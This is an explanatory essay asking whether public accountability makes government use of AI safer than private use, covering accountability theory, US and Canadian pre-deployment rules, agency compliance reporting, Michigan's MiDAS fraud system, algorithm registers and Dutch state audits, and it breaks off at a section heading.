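# Does public accountability make government use of AI safer than private use?

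## What accountability is and how safety can be compared

Governments and companies both use automated systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people. Some apply fixed rules, such as a formula for working out a tax bill. Others learn patterns from past data, and these are what people usually mean by artificial intelligence (AI). The organisation that puts a system to use is its deployer, whether or not it wrote the software. For example, a tax office or bank that uses a fraud-scoring tool bought from a vendor is the tool's deployer.

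When a system goes wrong, its deployer has to answer to somebody. A government department may have to answer to a court, a parliamentary committee, a state auditor and the newspapers, while a company answers mainly to regulators, customers, investors and people who sue it. Wider scrutiny may make departments use software more carefully, but they have also caused public disasters. Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme, demanded money from welfare recipients, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. We need a clear idea of what accountability is, and a way to measure safety other than counting scandals, before we can conclude much from either the scrutiny or the disasters.

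### The actor and the forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave the usual definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

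A tennis club's treasurer, for example, presents the accounts to the members once a year and explains where the money went. Someone asks why the new nets cost so much. The members vote to accept or reject the accounts, and if they are unhappy enough, they elect another treasurer. This example contains every part of the definition. If she only pinned the accounts to the clubhouse wall, the club would have transparency but not accountability, because nobody in particular would have the job of questioning her. Bovens made the same distinction for governments, arguing that open information helps a forum do its work but cannot replace the forum.

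Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences. Bovens thought it should, because without that threat an actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences must be possible but need not occur. He avoided the word "sanctions" because some forums get results without any power to punish. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, cannot formally sanction anyone but still secures redress. Similarly, auditors expose waste and suggest improvements, then parliament presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

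Accountability happens after the fact, so it can prevent harm only if people anticipate it. A treasurer who expects questions keeps her receipts, and officials who expect a bad verdict may change a policy before anyone has to give one. The whole safety case for accountability depends on how well this anticipation works.

Researchers have applied this model to software. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping about algorithmic systems, uses it directly. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds a third party, the affected public, to the actor and the forum. This makes sense because the people affected are not always the ones who judge. In the tennis club, the people who pay the bills also judge, but someone who loses a benefit because of a computer program is usually not the auditor or regulator who can question the agency, and may struggle to be heard by either.

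### Who asks the questions

Public accountability means accountability to bodies that act for citizens, and to the press and voters. Bovens counted at least five kinds of forum that a public organisation can face:

- political forums, such as voters, parliament and the media
- courts
- auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen
- professional peers, such as a medical tribunal
- interest groups and clients

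He had doubts about the last kind because citizens' panels often lack any power to judge or impose consequences. He also pointed out that the forums apply different standards, which he called the problem of many eyes. For example, an agency can satisfy its auditor on cost but lose a court case over fairness.

For a side-by-side view of government and business, a useful source is Mulgan (2001), in *The accountability of Community Sector Agencies*. Richard Mulgan's main interest was charities, but he set them against government departments and large listed companies in Australia. The arrangements for departments and companies looked roughly like this:

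| What the organisation answers for | Government department | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law and reporting its finances | Courts, Auditor-General | Courts, securities regulator, competition and consumer regulator |
| General policy and performance | Parliament, Auditor-General, freedom-of-information requests | Shareholders |
| A decision about one person | Internal review, freedom-of-information requests, ombudsman, tribunals and courts, anti-discrimination agencies | Complaints procedure, industry ombudsmen, courts, anti-discrimination agencies |

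The two columns are closest on legal compliance and furthest apart on general policy. A customer can complain about what she bought, but only the owners can demand that the company justify its overall conduct. Mulgan traced this difference to the goals of each sector. Profit is fairly easy to measure, so shareholders can judge the result and leave managers to choose the method. People disagree about what the public interest is, so citizens insist on fair procedure as well. In Goodin's *Democratic Accountability*, the state is accountable for its actions through hierarchy, and the market for its results through competition.

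This matters for automated systems because many complaints about them concern their methods. A shareholder who looks only at results has little reason to ask how a hiring program sorts applicants unless the sorting costs the company money.

### Leaving and being forced

Two further differences make a simple comparison of the sectors risky. One is that citizens usually cannot leave a public service, such as the tax office, for a competitor. Economists call switching suppliers "exit" and complaining "voice", terms that Albert Hirschman made popular in 1970. In Mulgan's account, customers have exit but no voice in a company's general policy. Users of public services often have voice but no exit. Paul (1992), in *Accountability in Public Services*, listed the reasons: the law may forbid other suppliers, a region may be able to support only one, or the nearest alternative may be too far away.

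Paul, who was then at the World Bank, argued that people leave a service if a better one elsewhere is worth the trouble of leaving, and complain if the likely improvement is worth the trouble of complaining. As a service gets closer to a monopoly, leaving becomes harder more quickly than complaining does, so people complain instead. For some services, neither is worth the effort. Poor people with little schooling usually have the weakest voice, even where there are many of them. Paul also argued that complaints achieve little if the agency's managers do not act on them, and that staff can then carry on with their "quiet life".

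People cannot always walk away from a company, though. When a screening program rejects a job applicant, the customer is the employer, not the applicant. A company has a commercial reason to care about such people only if they can cause it some expense, and there is evidence that this limits what companies tell investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. These filings must cover whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

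The other difference is coercion. Public officials, as Bovens noted, grant licences and subsidies, impose fines and put people in jail. A company that thinks a customer owes it money normally needs a court's help to seize it, whereas a tax office can often just deduct the sum from a refund. The same mistake can therefore do more damage when the state makes it. Criminal law does not make up for this. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from prosecution. Britain, France and the Netherlands allowed prosecution of local bodies but not of the organs of the central state, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland allowed both. Individual officials could still be prosecuted.

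### What "safer" means

A safer use of automated systems is one that does less harm for a given number of decisions. Four things go into that:

- How often serious errors occur. A serious error is a wrong decision that costs someone something important, such as their income, their job, their home or their liberty.
- How bad the errors are. A mistaken parking fine and a mistaken arrest each count as one error, which is why the number alone is not enough.
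- How long they last, both for the person affected and for the system, which may go on repeating the same mistake.
- Whether the victims get repair, such as their money back, a corrected record or compensation for what they lost in the meantime.

An agency that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if it takes longer to correct them. Suppose one agency wrongly stops 30 payments per 100,000 decisions and restores each within two weeks, while another wrongly stops only 10 but takes three years to restore them. Per 100,000 decisions, the first agency causes at most 60 weeks of missing payments and the second causes about 1,560, at least 26 times as many.

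Not using a system that would have helped also causes harm. Suppose a program could find people who are entitled to a benefit but have never claimed it. If a ministry shelves the program out of caution, those people stay poor, and journalists won't report an error because no one's claim was wrongly decided. A simple count of errors misses this harm, so an agency that deploys nothing would appear perfectly safe. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a full analysis has to subtract the harm a system prevents from the harm it causes.

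Governments may forgo considerable benefits by not using AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. This estimate measures labour, and it is hard to know how much harm to citizens the saved hours would prevent. The same report, as quoted in eolas Magazine, warns that avoiding AI where it would add value can itself erode trust in government.

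A fair comparison also needs similar tasks. A welfare agency's fraud detector will look dangerous beside a shop's product recommendations whoever runs it.

### Why counting scandals misleads

The obvious way to compare the sectors is to collect the known failures of each and see which pile is bigger. The trouble is that the size of a pile depends on three things at once:

visible failures = number of decisions × error rate × chance of exposure

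Only the error rate has to do with how careful the deployer is. Here is an invented example, with 100,000 decisions in each sector:

| | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 10 | 20 |
| Share that becomes known | 80% | 20% |
| Visible errors | 8 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 2 | 16 |

Suppose government makes half as many errors as companies, but its errors are four times as likely to become public. A newspaper reader would then see eight government failures for every four company failures, and would reasonably conclude that government is twice as dangerous.

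The hidden errors probably matter most, because an organisation can hardly repair a mistake that nobody has noticed. The 16 hidden company errors may therefore go on for years. A high chance of exposure makes a sector look worse, but it can also make the sector safer because errors that come to light can be repaired.

None of this shows that government is safer. If government made 16 errors, companies made eight, and half of each became known, the visible counts would still be eight and four, and the newspaper reader would be right. The number of decisions can also skew the comparison. If the companies in the table made a million decisions instead of 100,000, they would have 40 visible errors to government's eight, and most of that gap would come from the extra decisions.

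Something like this has happened with real data. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of bad conversations, by the researchers' estimate, rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Meanwhile the total number of such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. So the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%, even as more people came to harm. The figures lean heavily on data from one company, OpenAI, and the researchers gave a weight of only about 59% to the reading that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, a sixfold rise in recorded incidents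 is clearly a poor guide to what the chatbots were doing. (In their paper "exposure" means the amount of use, not the chance that a failure becomes public.)

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) takes a similar view of the same database, whose entries come almost entirely from English-language media reports and reflect what people report more than what occurs.

Government's errors may be more likely to come out than companies' errors, because auditors, ombudsmen and freedom-of-information laws exist partly to uncover official mistakes, while companies seldom publicise their own. In the sample that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the company reported the incident in its filings in 33 of 1,901 cases. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. But many government systems deal with poor people,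 whose complaints, if Paul is right, carry the least weight. The 80% and 20% in the table are guesses, used only to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Four views

Views on the question fall into roughly four camps. One holds that accountability produces rigour, meaning checks that stop harmful systems and let sound ones through. Bovens described the mechanism as learning, in which the possibility of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and other agencies can learn from the process because it is public.

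Sceptics reply that officials mostly learn to avoid blame, which causes delay. Bovens himself warned that overly rigorous control can create "rule-obsessed bureaucracies", and the OECD ranks governments among the most cautious adopters of AI. Caution could reflect rigour or fear, and one can tell which by checking whether agencies hold back only harmful systems or sound ones as well.

A third camp trusts market and legal pressure on companies. A PA Times column, *Does the Public Sector Experience Real Accountability?*, summarises and then disputes the argument that you can end a contract with a bad supplier but can only respond to a bad public service by voting. Supporters can also cite Konisky and Teodoro (2015), who studied American environmental law and argued that public agencies comply less than similar private firms and that regulators treat the agencies more leniently.

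The last view is that the rules an organisation works under and the resources it has matter more than its sector. Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, argued that neither sector is systematically more accountable and that each has its own forms of accountability. David Konisky's comments to UPI (2015) lend some support to the point about resources. He said the violations did not necessarily prove that public bodies were more reckless, since they often find it harder to raise the money to comply.

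## Checks before a government system goes live

Courts and auditors usually step in after somebody has lost money or a job. Some governments therefore make agencies examine an automated system before using it on the public. The United States and Canada both have detailed rules for this. The main weakness of both sets of rules is that the agency that wants the system also does most of the examining.

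### The US federal rule

The US rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI.

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, jobs, housing, government benefits or safety. For example, software that flags benefits claims as possible fraud is high-impact if staff stop payments mainly because of a flag, but software that only corrects the spelling in a benefits agency's letters is not.

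OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients or controlling the movement of robots that could injure people. An official who thinks a tool doesn't fit the definition can rebut the presumption by explaining why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must have. The agency must then publish a summary of the reasons.

For each high-impact use, the agency has to follow seven "minimum practices":

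- Testing before use. The tests have to reflect what is likely to happen in the real world, and the agency needs a plan for reducing the risks.
- An impact assessment. This is a written study of the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Somebody in the agency who did not help to build the system reviews the study, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
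- Monitoring. Staff keep checking for faults and harm once the system is running, including any that arise because the data or the setting has changed.
- Training. The people who operate the system learn how to interpret its output and when to act on it.
- Human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The fraud software, for example, might leave payments running until a person has looked at the flag.
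- Appeal. People whom a decision harms can get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Feedback. Users and the public can comment on the system, and the agency uses the comments in its decisions.

Testing, monitoring and appeals would catch different faults in the fraud software. Testing it on old claims would show how often it flags honest people, and monitoring would show whether it got worse after the benefit rules changed. An appeal would help someone who was wrongly flagged because of a fault that both had missed.

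A small, short pilot is exempt from these practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply them where it can. Only that officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, and only after concluding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk or block critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the practices and has no waiver.

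The memorandum also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. None of the seven practices would apply to such software, even if its formula wrongly cut thousands of benefits.

### What OMB kept from 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued in 2024. OMB kept most of the older memorandum, whose text is in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. M-24-10 already required agencies to test systems, write impact assessments, get an independent review, monitor systems, train staff, provide human oversight and hear appeals. It also used the phrase "principal basis", allowed waivers and required agencies to stop using systems that failed.

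The 2025 list omits several protections that were in the older rules. Under those rules, an agency had to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, and usually had to let them choose a human alternative. It also had to test whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups, and was not supposed to use one whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The loss of notice may matter most, since someone who doesn't know that software flagged her claim will find it hard to challenge the result.

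OMB also made it easier to decide that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make it if they notify the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place or switch the systems off. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, then contacted 28 agencies. The table gives some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

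| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented the practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| NASA | Reported one high-impact use, with the independent review and monitoring plan unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
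| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for another |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The best evidence that the rule changed something is that Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems. The department's systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where mistakes could be very serious. A completed form shows outsiders only that the department did a test. They would need the results to know how often the system is wrong.

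The relabelling is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two systems were Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA's was for managing records. An AI office assistant is seldom the main reason for a decision about anyone's rights, so the new labels may well be correct. But they freed both agencies from the requirements right at the deadline, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the agencies were correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

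Homeland Security is a more worrying case. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. It began using the app in May 2025 and rated it high-impact. In January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had neither a fail-safe nor an appeal process. The memorandum requires all three before deployment, or by the April deadline for systems already in use.

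The department finally updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries. But it also reported that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier safeguard entries. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the practices. ICE had also used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before listing it as deployed.

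ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other screened job applicants' résumés. The rule may have stopped these tools because they were risky, but the department did not explain why it dropped them.

Later in the year, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Only one had documents describing how staff had tested it, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write the checks down. They may be right, and five cases is a small sample, but nobody else can verify the tests without a record of them.

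The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI. A lack of staff may be part of the reason. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that job cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools.

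### Canada's questionnaire

Canada requires federal departments to score how risky a system is before they use it. They do this by completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data.

The assessment is an online questionnaire with roughly a hundred questions. Some are about risk: what the decision affects, whether its effects are reversible, how vulnerable the clients are, and where the data comes from. Others are about what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting people or checking the quality of the data. Each answer carries points. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, put the system in one of four levels:

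| Level | Risk score | Expected effects | Expert review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, and brief | None | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A person |

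A level III system also needs approval from the department's top civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At every level, the department must publish its assessment, test the data for bias and tell people how to challenge a decision.

A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose the fraud software scores 56%, which puts it at level III. The deduction moves it to level II, where it may make decisions without a human. So a department can remove the human decision-maker by scoring well on other safeguards. That could be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the points depend on the department's own account of them.

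The scoring makes a dishonest or careless rating easier to spot, because critics can dispute a particular answer in the published assessment. In the United States, they often have only a sentence or two about "principal basis" to dispute.

### Agencies that rate their own systems

In both countries, then, how much scrutiny a system gets depends mostly on what its deployer says about it. Agencies have a reason to avoid rating a system as high-impact, because that rating brings more work and possibly a delay.

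US federal agencies vary widely in the share of their AI uses they rate high-impact. Together they reported about 3,600 uses for 2025 and rated 12% of them high-impact, down from roughly 16% under similar labels in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. Health and Human Services rated only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

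Some of this reflects differences in the agencies' work. NASA rated one of its 425 uses high-impact, but most of its systems are still in research. Some of it may be honest confusion, since Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that some offices are unsure what to report. The health department's ratings are harder to excuse because OMB's definition of high-impact includes effects on human health. In 2024 the department put four uses in the riskier categories, and it labeled none of them high-impact in 2025. One of the four extracts details about parents from notices about children separated from their families. The department said that the tool only extracts data and so is not a principal basis for any decision. Even if that is true, the tool can still do harm if it gets names wrong.

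Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not. Homeland Security's January inventory listed 46 such uses among its active ones, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. Before the current rule, Just Security, a law and policy site, had criticised the same department for reading the 2024 test narrowly.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how self-rating can go wrong. It published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026 and rated none as high-impact. In September its inspector general described a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said it was not high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted a recommendation to improve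 how it identifies high-impact uses, but this outside check came five months after the deadline.

There is a reasonable case for letting agencies rate their own systems, since they know how their staff use each tool and a central office would struggle to examine thousands of them. Treating every tool as dangerous would also waste experts' time on low-risk ones such as spell-checkers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, complained in August 2026 that agencies were being "overly cautious". In a memo covered by FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact. It argued that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is not the principal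 basis for it.

This argument depends on the review being independent, and it often won't be. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software recommends ten, and the manager reads only those ten applications. She chooses among the ten, but the software has effectively rejected the other 390 people. Even when she reads an application, she may lean towards the software's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. Staff shortages make both problems worse. After cuts, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency cannot sensibly avoid safeguards by promising a human review it lacks the staff to do.

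Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested the easier question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would leave less room for argument but would also cover many harmless tools. Alternatively, agencies could keep rating their own systems while outsiders check a sample, with the power to overrule the ratings. Inspectors general could do the checking, but they are losing staff too. The average Cabinet department's inspector general office has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

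### Buying from a vendor

Governments buy most of their AI systems from companies, so an agency may have to assess software whose code and training data it has never seen. The simplest approach is to ask the vendor. More than 600 American public bodies, mainly state and local, belong to the GovAI Coalition, which publishes a form for vendors called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the product's purpose, data and performance.

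Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. They scored each answer from one to three for how much it revealed. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21 FactSheets, although 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance.

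The results that vendors did give were often of little use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing what the test was, since most of the questions could have been easy. Another claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which would help the buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

The interviews help explain this. Completed FactSheets are usually public, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry about lawsuits and competitors. The coalition mostly checks that the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation, and some vendors may reveal more in private. But a buyer who relies only on the form will often know almost nothing about how well the product works.

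An agency can learn much more by testing the product itself, which it can do without the code. It could take 1,000 old benefit claims for which it knows the right answers, run them through the software and count the mistakes. OMB memorandum M-25-21 specifically allows this kind of test when the agency can't see inside a system. It also advises agencies to make sure that the vendor hasn't trained its software on the test cases, since the software could then do better on the test than it would on new claims.

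Such a test needs people who can design it and understand the results. Officials told GAO they had limited access to data scientists who could do this, according to ExecutiveGov's coverage of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which contractors had built. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. If the two did not match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire and treat a missing or unsatisfactory reply as evidence of fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

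For nearly two years MiDAS made many of these findings without human involvement. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Even a 44% error rate makes a process for accusing people of fraud unfit for use. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

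Officials could easily have found errors this common by checking just 50 of the software's findings by hand before the launch, since about 46 would likely have been wrong. The system went live despite whatever testing the state and its contractors did.

The current US memorandum might not prevent a repeat of MiDAS. It binds only federal agencies, and even a similar federal system could fall outside it because MiDAS relied heavily on fixed rules. Canada's directive would cover such a system and require a person to make the final decision if the system scored at level III or above.

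Michigan refunded about $21 million to people it had wrongly accused. Claimants also sued over the harm the seizures had caused them, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state agreed to settle the case for $20 million in 2022, seven years after it began.

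## Public registers and state auditors

An agency's rating of its own system is easier to trust if outsiders can check it. Governments allow this mainly through algorithm registers and state auditors. An algorithm register is a public list in which agencies describe the automated systems they use. It covers many systems but gives only a little information about each. A state auditor is an independent public body that examines government spending and performance. It studies only a few systems, but does so closely and can ask for documents that the public never sees.

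### What a register entry contains

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022, and Britain made its version compulsory for central government departments in 2024.

An entry in the Dutch register has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning, and metadata. For software that picks out housing benefit claims for checking, the entry would name the agency and the software's purpose, then cover the legal basis, the risks, the data it uses, and whether it learns by itself.

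Publication is supposed to prompt questions about how the government uses the software. Suppose a journalist sees in the entry that the software uses claimants' postcodes. She asks the agency why, and a member of parliament who reads her article asks the minister the same question. A claimant's lawyer might also cite the entry in an appeal. If nobody does any of this, the agency has disclosed its use of the software but has not had to justify it.

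### What registers leave out

The chain can't start if a register entry lacks the important facts. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, studied what registers ask agencies to disclose. They collected 8,368 records from national registers and international collections, covering 72 countries, and sorted the contents into 23 kinds of information. They then counted which registers asked for each kind and how often agencies supplied it.

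| Information | Registers that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Name of the system and responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Evaluation by outsiders | France, United States |
| How to appeal | United States |

People can learn from nearly every register that a system exists, but only the American one is designed to include how to challenge it, and agencies often leave the appeals field empty. On average, American agencies completed each field in only 55% of the records, and Homeland Security did not update its inventory until three months after the April 2026 deadline. Argentina's records were 100% complete, but Argentina asked for only five kinds of information, so a partly completed American record can still contain more.

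Das and Guha also compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch register with 168 Dutch records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection. They could match only nine. They probably missed some matches because the same system can have different names. The European collection also includes many pilots, which Dutch agencies don't have to register. Still, anyone who relied on one of these lists would miss most of what is in the other.

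Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries and coded what each revealed about the software, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. The coding depended partly on their interpretation, and they did not measure how often they agreed with one another. The simple counts are more reliable. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appeared in the register. About 86% of the systems were for use by government employees, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system relied on.

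The entries seldom explained how agencies trained their staff, and many did not mention that the software could be wrong. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet the entry gives almost no detail on how officers review a flag. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not whether the officers have to act on its flags. The researchers studied only the entries, not the work itself, so the agency may well train its officers properly.

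The register also doesn't name Chinook, a much-criticised tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications. It may appear under another name, or the department may not count it as AI. Das and colleagues also cite a count of 303 automated government tools in Canada. Only 4% of them had a published assessment, although Canada's directive may not cover them all.

Germany has no federal register, so Peljto and colleagues examined the two platforms closest to one. They turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside. The federal government's own platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), is voluntary and described 115 active systems in May 2026. It did reasonably well on basic facts, such as what a system is for and who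 is responsible for it. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform, which mainly promotes research and innovation, published no risk assessments.

Every item on the German checklists counts equally, so a missing logo matters as much to the score as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The overall scores are therefore less useful than the specific gaps. The most important gap may be that neither platform gives citizens a proper way to ask a question or report a mistake.

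There is less evidence on whether registers lead to scrutiny in practice. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that Dutch oversight bodies and civil society groups got limited use out of the register. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. But she also found that filling in an entry made officials consider whether they could justify the system, what law allowed it and how they were managing the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". A register may therefore make some systems safer even if hardly anyone reads it, because officials have to think through these questions to complete an entry.

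### How the Netherlands Court of Audit examines an algorithm

An auditor doesn't have to rely on what an agency chooses to publish. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which reports to parliament and is not a court of law despite its name, began examining government algorithms in 2020. It uses the word "algorithm" for both software that follows fixed rules and software that learns from data.

The auditors first asked ministries to list their algorithms that made predictions or recommendations and substantially affected government behaviour or decisions about people and businesses. Almost every ministry said it had no central list, which makes it hard for a minister to know what software is in use and manage its risks. Some said the audit was their first step towards a realistic picture of what they were using.

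No comprehensive standard for such an audit existed either, so the auditors wrote one. The framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) has five perspectives:

- Governance and accountability. Auditors check who is responsible for the algorithm, including its maintenance after launch.
- Model and data. They look at the quality of the data, possible bias, and whether anyone tests the output.
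- Privacy. The agency needs a legal basis for using personal data and should use no more than it needs.
- IT general controls. These are ordinary precautions such as passwords, back-ups, and limits on who can change the software.
- Ethics. This covers human control, preventing harm, fairness and explanation. Auditors examine it through the other four perspectives, for example by looking for bias in the data.

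The auditors tried the framework on three algorithms. One selected citizens' applications for extra checks, another detected non-standard objects for inspectors, and the third used facial recognition to control access to a site or building. The auditors concluded that government algorithms were not a "black box" to them. But this was in 2021, when ministries classed no more than 10% of their algorithms as sophisticated. It would be harder to conclude the same about the large language models that agencies use now.

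One agency had designed its software to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that staff would investigate for themselves instead of copying the computer's answer. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, although it may make the flag harder to explain to the applicant. In another case, the agency had complied with privacy law by not storing the data, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly.

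The worst problem was outsourcing. Outside organisations managed two of the three algorithms, and officials assumed that these organisations had proper controls but could not prove it. The auditors found that the responsible minister had no information on the quality of the algorithm and "refers to the supplier instead". This breaks accountability, because Parliament can question the minister but the minister cannot answer. The supplier might be able to answer, but it is accountable mainly to whoever signed its contract. The auditors recommended that ministries ask suppliers for formal evidence, such as reports by IT auditors, and settle liability in the contract.

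### Three passes and six failures

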